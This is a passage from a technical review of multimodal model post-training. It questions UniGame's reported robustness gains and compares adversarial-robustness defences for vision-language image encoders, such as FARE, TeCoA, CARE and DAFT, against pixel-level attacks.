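Models that scored around 70% on VQAv2 scored between 25% and 29% on AdVQA, while people scored 91%. Most models did no better than a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each question type. A model that could read text in images did best, at 33.5%, because many of the questions require reading text.

The workers who wrote AdVQA's questions were trying to fool a different model from Janus-Pro, though Su and colleagues call the dataset a test of adversarial robustness. The effect was partly specific to one trained copy of that earlier model, which scored 10.3%, while a second copy trained from a different random seed scored 26.6%. For a model from 2025, AdVQA is a set of hard questions about ordinary photographs. The photographs come from COCO, as do those in VQAv2, so the shift from UniGame's training data is almost entirely in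 the questions.

Sheng and colleagues found an early sign that changing image and text vectors alone does not help models answer AdVQA questions. The large version of VILLA, which was trained with adversarial changes to these vectors, scored 25.8% on AdVQA, while UNITER, a similar model trained without them, scored 26.9%. Undecoded changes also gave weak results in UniGame's ablation, although Su and colleagues did not test those versions on AdVQA.

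### The results on Janus-Pro

The table gives the central comparison, in per cent.

| Model | VQAv2 | NaturalBench | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B (starting model) | 78.2 | 73.8 | 34.2 |
| After SFT | 79.5 | 73.9 | 36.4 |
| After UniGame | 83.4 | 78.6 | 40.4 |

SFT gained 1.3 points on VQAv2, 2.2 on AdVQA and almost nothing on NaturalBench, while UniGame gained 5.2, 6.2 and 4.8 on the same tests. If these figures are right, nearly all of UniGame's in-distribution gain carried over to both harder tests. UniGame still got about three in five AdVQA questions wrong.

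SFT improved Janus-Pro only slightly here, much less than it improved PaliGemma, which still had to learn the expected form of answer. Janus-Pro had already been instruction-tuned and had much less to gain. Ordinary fine-tuning also raised Janus-Pro's scores very little in *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025), where LoRA training on captioned and generated images raised MMMU from 36.3 to 37.4, POPE from 86.2 to 86.7 and GenEval from 0.73 to 0.74.

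Su and colleagues describe their NaturalBench scores as group accuracy, which requires all four answers in a group to be right, but that can't be correct. A group accuracy of 73.8% would be far from anything the benchmark's own paper found in its tests of 55 models, as the figures below show.

| Model | Single answers correct | Whole groups correct |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50.0 | 6.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.3 | 12.7 |
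| InternVL2-8B | 74.0 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.7 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.9 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 39.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 55.1 |
| People | 97.5 | 92.1 |

If 73.8% were group accuracy, Janus-Pro-7B would be almost 19 points above o3. If it is plain accuracy, the share of single answers that are correct, it is what one would expect of a model this size. Guessing would then score 50% instead of 6%, and UniGame's gain of 4.8 points would still be a real improvement. Judging by models with similar scores, that gain might correspond to a rise in group accuracy from about 23% to about 33%, but this estimate assumes that UniGame improves the consistency of answers within a group as much as a generally better model would. Plain accuracy also gives 50% to a model that always answers "yes", which is the behaviour NaturalBench was designed to penalise.

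Su and colleagues chose the limit on $\delta$ for its trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy, and they report that a limit a quarter as large gained only 1.7 points on NaturalBench. If they used NaturalBench to choose the limit, its final score is somewhat inflated. The results also seem to come from one training run per method. Error estimates for such experiments often cover only the choice of test questions, and *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* interprets its own small benchmark changes cautiously because its estimates leave out variation between training runs. Gains of five points are probably too large to be due to chance, but SFT's gains of 0.1 and 1.3 points could be.

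### The missing comparison with reconstruction and rewards

Su and colleagues argue that reconstruction and reward-based methods, unlike UniGame, never search for a model's weak points, because they optimise a fixed target on fixed data and so only refine behaviour the model already has. The argument is reasonable, but the experiments don't test it. The two robustness tests included only Janus-Pro, SFT and UniGame, so there are no results for RecA, T2I-R1 or any other reconstruction or reward-based method.

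The comparison for rewards would not have been hard to arrange, because T2I-R1 and *PairUni* (2025) also start from Janus-Pro. *PairUni* uses RL on both questions and image-generation prompts, but it measures understanding on MME, POPE, MMStar and MMMU. None of these benchmarks pairs images as NaturalBench does or uses questions that people wrote to fool a model.

The closest thing to a side-by-side test combines two of the methods. Su and colleagues took Harmon-1.5B after RecA and trained it further with UniGame for 5,000 steps. MMMU rose from 35.7 to 36.2 and GenEval stayed at 0.86. On UnifiedBench, which has a model describe a picture and redraw it from the description, then compares the two pictures, the score rose from 66.9 to 68.2. UniGame therefore doesn't seem to undo RecA's gains, but these figures don't show which method makes a model more robust.

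### The re-test in TorchUMM

Luo and colleagues tested all their models with the same preprocessing, inference settings and scoring. RecA, UniGame and the other methods also differ in training data, so the comparison is between full training recipes. The table shows the results for BAGEL. UniCoT and IRG add written reasoning to image generation, and MM-Vet is a set of open-ended questions that need several skills at once.

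| BAGEL | DPGBench | GenEval | WISE | MMMU | MM-Vet | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 84.1 | 78.8 | 0.399 | 51.9 | 65.9 | 71.6 |
| RecA | 85.2 | 83.1 | 0.423 | 52.3 | 66.1 | 51.6 or 72.8 |
| UniCoT | 83.5 | 77.9 | 0.404 | 53.1 | 64.5 | 73.0 |
| SFT | 83.0 | 78.0 | 0.227 | 52.6 | 61.2 | 73.1 |
| IRG | 81.8 | 72.1 | 0.384 | 48.0 | 40.7 | 68.0 |
| UniGame | 65.8 | 85.8 | 0.403 | 52.4 | 60.7 | 72.2 |

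RecA performs best overall. Its gains on GenEval and DPGBench are close to those its developers reported for the same model. The detailed results also match, with scores rising from 51.0 to 61.8 for placing objects and from 61.8 to 74.3 for giving each object the right colour, while counting hardly changed. Its only clear loss in editing was on multi-turn edits, where the score fell from 4.45 to 4.28.

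The exception is MathVista, a test of mathematical questions about diagrams and charts. The main results show BAGEL's score falling from 71.6 to 51.6 after RecA. Such a large drop would be hard to explain, because RecA barely changed any other understanding score and leaves BAGEL's understanding part frozen. The 51.6 is most likely a typing error. An appendix gives 72.8 for the same model, with 79.8% on multiple-choice questions and 64.6% on the rest, and the overall score can't be lower than both. The appendix and the main results also disagree about Janus-Pro after SFT, with one giving 35.4 and the other 44.2. The breakdown again supports the higher figure, so SFT probably raised the score slightly from 42.8 rather than lowering it.

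If the re-test kept BAGEL's understanding part frozen, as RecA's developers did, the remaining differences in RecA's row (0.4 on MMMU, 0.2 on MM-Vet and 1.2 on MathVista) are measurement noise. UniGame's gains of 0.5 on MMMU and 0.6 on MathVista are too small to distinguish from such noise, but its loss of 5.2 on MM-Vet is much larger.

### Large drops on a single benchmark

UniGame gave BAGEL the highest GenEval score in the table and by far the lowest DPGBench score. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a tradeoff, with better composition but less fidelity to detailed prompts. Better composition is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the GenEval score, which depends on an object detector and can rise just because the look of a picture changes.

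The 18-point loss on DPGBench is harder to explain. A generator that had become much worse at detail would probably also do worse on WISE and editing, but those scores hardly changed. The damage may be limited to long prompts, which DPGBench uses, or that one evaluation may have gone wrong. The trade-off was also specific to BAGEL, since Janus-Pro's DPGBench score went from 83.7 to 83.9 after UniGame.

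SFT produced an even larger drop in TokenFlow, another unified model, from 71.29 to 22.16 on DPGBench. Again, the other benchmarks showed no similar drop. GenEval went from 52.2 to 52.0, and WISE rose from 0.306 to 0.328, so the DPGBench result is a poor example of what SFT usually does. SFT lowered GenEval scores more consistently, on all six models that Luo and colleagues trained with it, by less than a point for three of them and by 7.7 points for Show-o2. It also nearly halved BAGEL's WISE score, with losses in every subject from culture to chemistry, so that result is unlikely to be a single reporting error.

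### UniGame's other gains did not reappear

For Janus-Pro, the model behind UniGame's main claims, both papers report results on MMBench and on the three benchmarks in this table.

| Janus-Pro-7B | Su and colleagues, before | Su and colleagues, after UniGame | Luo and colleagues, before | Luo and colleagues, after UniGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 41.0 | 43.8 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| GenEval | 80 | 82 | 78.9 | 78.7 |
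| WISE | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.381 | 0.373 |

The starting scores agree fairly well, but the re-test doesn't reproduce the gains. On MMBench, Su and colleagues reported UniGame 3.7 points ahead of SFT, while both score about 70% in the re-test. The two papers share three authors, so hostility to the method can't be the reason. The re-test may have used a different training run or a different judge for WISE, but either explanation would still leave doubt about whether the gain is general.

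The WISE result also undermines UniGame's headline claim, a 4.66-point gain in consistency between a model's understanding and generation, because WISE accounts for 3.2 of those points. Su and colleagues compute the consistency score as 0.6 times UnifiedBench plus 0.4 times WISE, both on a scale of 0 to 100.

Luo and colleagues did not test on VQAv2, NaturalBench or AdVQA, so the evidence for UniGame's robustness gains still comes only from the original experiment, which used one model and a mislabelled metric. A re-test by some of the UniGame researchers did not reproduce the gains it checked.

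## Does post-training protect against images altered to deceive the model?

Pixel attacks change each colour value in an image by no more than a set limit. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 4/255 lets an attacker change a value of 100 to anything from 96 to 104. Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered images, and robust accuracy is its accuracy on images that a stated attack has altered within a stated limit.

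Such small changes can matter because a picture contains so many values. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 pixel picture, each scaled from 0 to 1, and every weight is 0.001 or −0.001. If each value goes up or down by 4/255 at random, the changes mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.006. If each change instead has the same sign as its weight, the changes add up and move the score by 2.4. Real models are more complicated, but choosing changes by their effect on the score also works on them.

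### How attacks and adversarial training work

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the picture. For each colour value, the gradient shows whether raising or lowering it would make the answer worse. The standard attack for testing models, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses this information repeatedly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, write one step as

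$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_\varepsilon\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})\big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a pixel value has changed by more than $\varepsilon$, the projection $\mathrm{Proj}_\varepsilon$ moves it back to that limit. With steps of 1/255 and a limit of 4/255, a pixel value of 100 whose gradient stays positive rises to 104 in four steps and then stays there.

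Adversarial training runs this attack on the training pictures and teaches the model to answer correctly anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss. UniGame's objective has the same form, but UniGame changes visual tokens instead of pixels, so its results don't show whether the trained model resists pixel attacks.

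PGD may miss the most harmful change to an image, so a model can withstand the attack without being robust. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. Researchers can lower that limit by using stronger attacks and adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account.

### What ordinary post-training does

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 images from each of two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions and can exceed 100.

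The evaluation used two attacks. The single attack runs 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD with an adaptive step size, against one reference answer. The ensemble attack uses several reference answers, then attacks again at higher numerical precision on the images where it failed.

With a limit of 8/255, the single attack lowered LLaVA's captioning score from 100.3 to 5.1 and its question-answering accuracy from 54.6% to 12.5%. The ensemble attack lowered them to 1.1 and 0%. Ordinary SFT did not protect the model, just as ordinary fine-tuning does not protect CLIP.

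Malik and colleagues did not test ordinary RL. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence. They altered 300 photographs within a limit of 16/255 and checked whether VLMs still identified the original object. Qwen3-VL-8B, from a family whose post-training combines SFT, distillation and RL, identified it in 28.7% of captions and 37.9% of answers, down from 100%. For LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 21.3% and 22.6%. The two models have different encoders, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RL. But RL that rewards correct answers about ordinary pictures gives a model no practice with altered ones, so there is little reason to expect it to help much.

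### TeCoA and FARE

Most defences for VLMs adversarially fine-tune the image encoder. Many build on TeCoA (2022), which uses class labels, or FARE (2024), which doesn't. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, set out the two objectives:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{TeCoA}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(z_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

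$$\theta_{\mathrm{FARE}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} \big\lVert f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\big\rVert_2^2$$

In TeCoA, $z_\theta$ contains the similarities between the picture and a caption for each class, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. The encoder learns to match an altered picture to the right class.

In FARE, $f_\theta$ is the encoder being trained and $f_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the original CLIP encoder. FARE uses the same distance as the simple penalty that protected CLIP's features during ordinary fine-tuning, but the new encoder receives an adversarially altered image. A FARE encoder can replace CLIP in a trained VLM without further training because its output stays close to CLIP's.

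Nguyen and colleagues trained both methods on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255 and tested them at the same limit with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a large CLIP encoder. The last row shows CARE, a method discussed later that combines the other two.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, attacked |
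|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 32.4 |
| CARE | 78.1 | 47.1 | 62.2 | 34.5 |

Both older methods protect substantially, even on datasets not used in training. TeCoA, which was trained with ImageNet's class names, is 11 points more robust than FARE on ImageNet but has no lead on the other datasets. It also loses 19 points of clean accuracy on those datasets, much as ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet lowers CLIP's scores elsewhere.

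### Which stage of training should include attacks

Malik and colleagues instead started with encoders that other researchers had already trained to resist attacks. Their main choice, AdvXLCLIP-L, learned to match images with texts as CLIP does, but from attacked images in a web-scale dataset. It has the same architecture as LLaVA's usual encoder.

They first gave this encoder LLaVA's standard two-stage tuning. They then added three-step attacks, limited to 4/255, during the second stage, keeping the encoder frozen as usual. The table shows average results under test attacks limited to 8/255.

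| Encoder and tuning | Captioning, clean | Captioning, single attack | Captioning, ensemble | Questions, clean | Questions, single attack | Questions, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, ordinary tuning | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial tuning | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 34.0 | 30.2 |

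Most of the improvement over FARE comes from the encoder's pre-training. Under the ensemble attack, the best model leads FARE by 30.4 points in captioning, and the lead is already 28.5 points with ordinary tuning. In question answering, the encoder accounts for 11.7 of the 16.0 points. Adversarial tuning adds a smaller benefit, mainly in question answering under the strongest attack, and lowers scores on clean images by 4.0 points in captioning and 2.4 in question answering.

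Adversarial tuning did not work with the ordinary CLIP encoder. On clean images, the captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and the question-answering score from 54.6% to 36.6%, while scores under the ensemble attack stayed near zero. The encoder was frozen, so the attack could still corrupt its output. Malik and colleagues suggest that training on such fragile features disrupts the connection between vision and language.

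They also varied which stages of LLaVA's training included the attacks. Adding them to the first stage as well changed the ensemble scores from 43.5 to 42.0 in captioning and from 30.2% to 30.7% in question answering. These changes are too small to justify the extra computation.

Updating the encoder during adversarial tuning made a larger difference. When only the second stage included attacks, it lowered the captioning score under the ensemble attack from 43.5 to 35.1, even though clean performance rose slightly. The drop grew with the strength of the attack, from 1.7 points under the single attack at a limit of 4/255 to 6.0 at 8/255 and 8.3 under the ensemble attack.

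Malik and colleagues conclude that tuning should preserve the robust features learned in pre-training. Losing those features would resemble the damage that ordinary fine-tuning does to CLIP's features. The mechanism is less clear here than with CLIP, because the tuning also used only three attack steps. Using five did not help when the encoder was frozen, but they don't report that comparison with the encoder being trained.

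A cheaper test can help to choose an encoder before anyone builds the full VLM. It trains only a linear map $W$ from the robust encoder's output to CLIP's, by minimising

$$1 - \cos\big(f_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(x),\; W f_{\mathrm{robust}}(x)\big)$$

It then measures zero-shot classification under attack, where encoders adversarially trained on image-text pairs did much better than those trained that way on ImageNet alone. The full models followed the same pattern. An ImageNet-only encoder scored 7.3 in captioning under the ensemble attack, lower than FARE's score, although it was also a smaller network than the others.

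### Preference optimisation under strong attacks

AdPO (2025) applies preference optimisation to the image encoder. It trains the encoder to prefer correct outputs on clean images and to reject the outputs that attacked images produce. The method is related to DPO, but it trains on attacks as well as preferences.

In Malik and colleagues' tests, AdPO did better than FARE on both clean and attacked images but was similarly limited under the ensemble attack. They attribute this limitation to both methods' need to keep the new encoder compatible with a VLM built around CLIP. Changing the form of the loss doesn't remove that need.

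This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the constraint's effect. AdvXLCLIP-L was free of the constraint, but it was also trained on far more varied data than AdPO and FARE, which used ImageNet. The weak result of the ImageNet-only encoder suggests that removing the constraint is not enough by itself.

### Clean and robust accuracy at different depths

Adversarial fine-tuning usually lowers clean accuracy. To find out which layers are responsible, Nie and colleagues replaced CLIP's layers with FARE's one after another, starting at the input. On Caltech256, a set of images of everyday objects, replacing the layer that first processes the pixels raised robust accuracy from 0% to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention layer as well raised it to 80.7%, close to the highest level reached.

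Replacing deeper layers added little robustness, and it gradually lowered both clean and robust accuracy on pictures of flowers, a subject far from FARE's ImageNet training. Robustness therefore seems to depend mainly on early layers, while much of the harm to other abilities comes from changes to later ones.

FARE's first layer responded less to fine detail and more to broad shapes than CLIP's did. Its first attention layer produced nearly the same output for any image. The average cosine similarity between its outputs for a plain white image and for random photographs was 0.95, compared with 0.37 for CLIP.

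R-Adapt, the method that Nie and colleagues propose, imitates both changes and leaves all of CLIP's weights frozen. It blurs the image slightly and then modifies the output $h$ of the first attention layer:

$$\hat h = \alpha A + \beta h$$

The array $A$, called an anchor, is the same for every image. In the strongest version, R-Adapt+, $\alpha$ is 0.8, $\beta$ is 0.2, and $A$ is learned from 2,000 attacked images. The table gives average percentage accuracy on 16 datasets, with a limit of 4/255.

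| Method | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.8 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 49.6 | 48.2 |
| FARE | 56.2 | 52.8 |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0 | 57.2 |

The attacked scores are probably too high for all three defences. FARE loses only 3.4 points to the attack here, compared with 28.7 on Nguyen and colleagues' 13 datasets and 36.7 in Wang and colleagues' tests, both at the same limit. The tests share many datasets, but not all. R-Adapt+ also scored higher under APGD (57.2%) than under PGD (53.5%), although APGD is normally the stronger attack.

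Nie and colleagues don't describe an attack adapted to the blur and the anchor, so the true robust accuracy of R-Adapt+ remains uncertain. The layer experiment may share this weakness, since it used the same kind of attack. The improvement in clean accuracy doesn't depend on the attack, so it is more certain.

A model can gain robustness from large-scale pre-training without losing much accuracy on clean images. A larger version of AdvXLCLIP scored 122.7 on clean COCO captioning, slightly above CLIP's 121.3. Under the ensemble attack, it scored 57.2, while CLIP scored 1.6.

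### Adding captions or combining encoders

Other recent methods keep the usual approach of fine-tuning the whole encoder and try to improve on TeCoA and FARE. Wang and colleagues replaced class labels with full captions, which describe more of a picture. Their dual adversarial fine-tuning (DAFT) minimises

$$\max\big(\cos(f_\theta(x'),t^-) - \cos(f_\theta(x'),t^+) + 0.2,\; 0\big) + 0.5\,\lVert f_\theta(x') - f_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

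Here $x'$ is the attacked picture, $t^+$ the vector of its own caption, and $t^-$ the vector of the most similar wrong caption in the batch. If the picture's similarity is 0.25 to the right caption and 0.20 to the wrong one, the first part of the loss is 0.15. It reaches zero only when the similarity to the right caption is higher by at least 0.2. The second part is FARE's loss.

All the encoders in the next table were trained on COCO with a perturbation limit of 4/255, and the attacked scores use the same limit. The classification scores cover 11 datasets. The other results are for LLaVA-1.5 with its CLIP encoder replaced by the trained one.

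| Encoder | Classification, clean | Classification, attacked | Captioning, clean | Captioning, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 40.4 | 16.5 | 64.7 | 20.9 | 43.0 | 21.3 |
| FARE | 58.3 | 21.6 | 82.7 | 30.6 | 48.1 | 23.6 |
| DAFT | 57.4 | 23.0 | 80.8 | 32.7 | 47.5 | 24.5 |

DAFT scores one or two points higher than FARE under attack and about as much lower on clean images. Most of its robustness comes from the half of its loss taken from FARE. With perturbations limited to 2/255, robust classification accuracy was 37.7% with that half alone, 33.7% with the caption half alone and 38.9% with both.

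The large gap between TeCoA and FARE may be partly due to the training data. COCO has only 80 object categories, so TeCoA learned from far fewer labels than it did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, where it was almost as robust as FARE on new datasets.

Nguyen and colleagues combine TeCoA and FARE in a method called CARE. It trains one encoder with each objective, and each also learns to match part of the other's output on clean pictures so that the two don't drift apart. After every step, CARE updates a third encoder, a form of weight averaging:

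$$\theta_{\mathrm{CARE}} \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\mathrm{CARE}} + 0.001\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\theta_{\mathrm{Align}} + \theta_{\mathrm{Inv}}\big)$$

$\theta_{\mathrm{Align}}$ comes from the encoder trained with TeCoA's objective and $\theta_{\mathrm{Inv}}$ from the one trained with FARE's. At a limit of 4/255, the merged encoder's robust accuracy on the 13 unfamiliar datasets was 34.5%, higher than either source encoder's (28.4% and 33.3%). On ImageNet, its 47.1% fell between their 49.4% and 37.6%.

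CARE's benefit was smaller in other tests. In LLaVA, its question-answering accuracy under attack was 23.0%, compared with 20.7% for FARE, but its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 45.0% compared with 48.0%. Both methods scored 31.9 on captioning under attack. With a smaller CLIP encoder, CARE improved accuracy on unaltered images but was no more robust overall than TeCoA.

### Defences added when the model is in use

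Some defences need no training. Malik and colleagues added random noise to each picture before passing it to an ordinary LLaVA model. This raised the model's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little effect on clean performance. Noise disturbs the attack's carefully computed change more than the picture's content. Adding it raised the average cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean pictures from 0.53 to 0.71.

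The noise defence still helped when the attack averaged its loss over many noisy copies of the picture. But Malik and colleagues say the results don't extend to fully adaptive attackers who know everything about the defence. They recommend noise only when the attacker doesn't know how the system processes its inputs.

Changing the prompt helped less. Earlier work using only the single attack had found that a warning such as "the image could be adversarially perturbed" made ordinary VLMs more robust. Under the ensemble attack, adding a warning or random text to the prompt made ordinary models only marginally more robust, but it helped more when the encoder was already robust.

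Test-time prompt adaptation optimises the prompt's internal vectors for each picture, rather than adding a fixed sentence, while the model's weights stay frozen. Nie and colleagues point out in their review of such methods that this slows the model down considerably. Learning a prompt in advance avoids that delay, but such prompts often transfer poorly to new tasks.

### What carries over to other attacks and tasks

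Protection weakens when an attacker changes the pixels by more than the limit used in training. Nguyen and colleagues trained encoders with a limit of 2/255, then doubled it to 4/255 in testing. On the 13 unfamiliar datasets, FARE's robust accuracy fell from 43.1% to 20.5% and TeCoA's from 43.6% to 27.0%. Training with a limit of 4/255 raised robust accuracy at that limit to about 32% for both methods but lowered their clean accuracy.

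Malik and colleagues' adversarial tuning helped more consistently. They trained at a limit of 4/255, and tuning raised COCO captioning scores under the ensemble attack by 3.9, 4.0 and 3.1 points at limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The model was also about as robust to two other gradient-based attacks as to APGD.

Robustness also extended to attacks meant to provoke toxic replies. One test paired altered pictures with about 1,200 harmful prompts. The table shows how many replies a classifier judged toxic.

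| Encoder and tuning | Limit 16/255 | Limit 128/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 626 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, ordinary tuning | 217 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial tuning | 196 | 261 |

None of these models had trained on such attacks. FARE's protection disappeared at the larger limit, while most of AdvXLCLIP-L's remained.

A robust encoder did not protect a model that also used an ordinary one. Malik and colleagues combined CLIP with AdvXL-G, a robust encoder related to AdvXLCLIP. Under the single attack at 8/255, the combined model scored 10.9 on COCO captions, compared with 8.4 for CLIP alone and 75.6 for AdvXL-G alone, so the attack could succeed through the weaker encoder.

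### Do robust encoders handle natural shifts better?

Adversarial fine-tuning did not generally improve accuracy on unaltered pictures in unfamiliar styles. Nguyen and colleagues compared the original CLIP with three versions fine-tuned on images altered by at most 4/255 per pixel. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, CLIP scored 87.9%, CARE 82.2%, FARE 80.2% and TeCoA 74.3%. On drawings, CARE was 0.7 points better than CLIP, while FARE was 2.9 points worse and TeCoA 5.4 points worse.

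Ordinary corruption gave a similar result. Malik and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity and measured what percentage of its score each model lost between the mildest and strongest levels. The averages below are calculated from their figures.

| Test | CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captioning, average of 15 corruptions | 24 | 52 | 36 |
| Fog | 14 | 84 | 61 |
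| Low contrast | 31 | 94 | 95 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 34 | 56 | 31 |
| JPEG compression | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| VQAv2 questions, average of 15 corruptions | 13 | 18 | 14 |

Malik and colleagues emphasise that AdvXLCLIP-L is more robust than FARE, but ordinary CLIP lost the least on average in both tasks. The pattern fits the changes that Nie and colleagues found in FARE's early layers. An encoder that ignores fine detail should be robust to JPEG compression, which mostly alters detail, but fog and low contrast weaken the broad differences in brightness it depends on.
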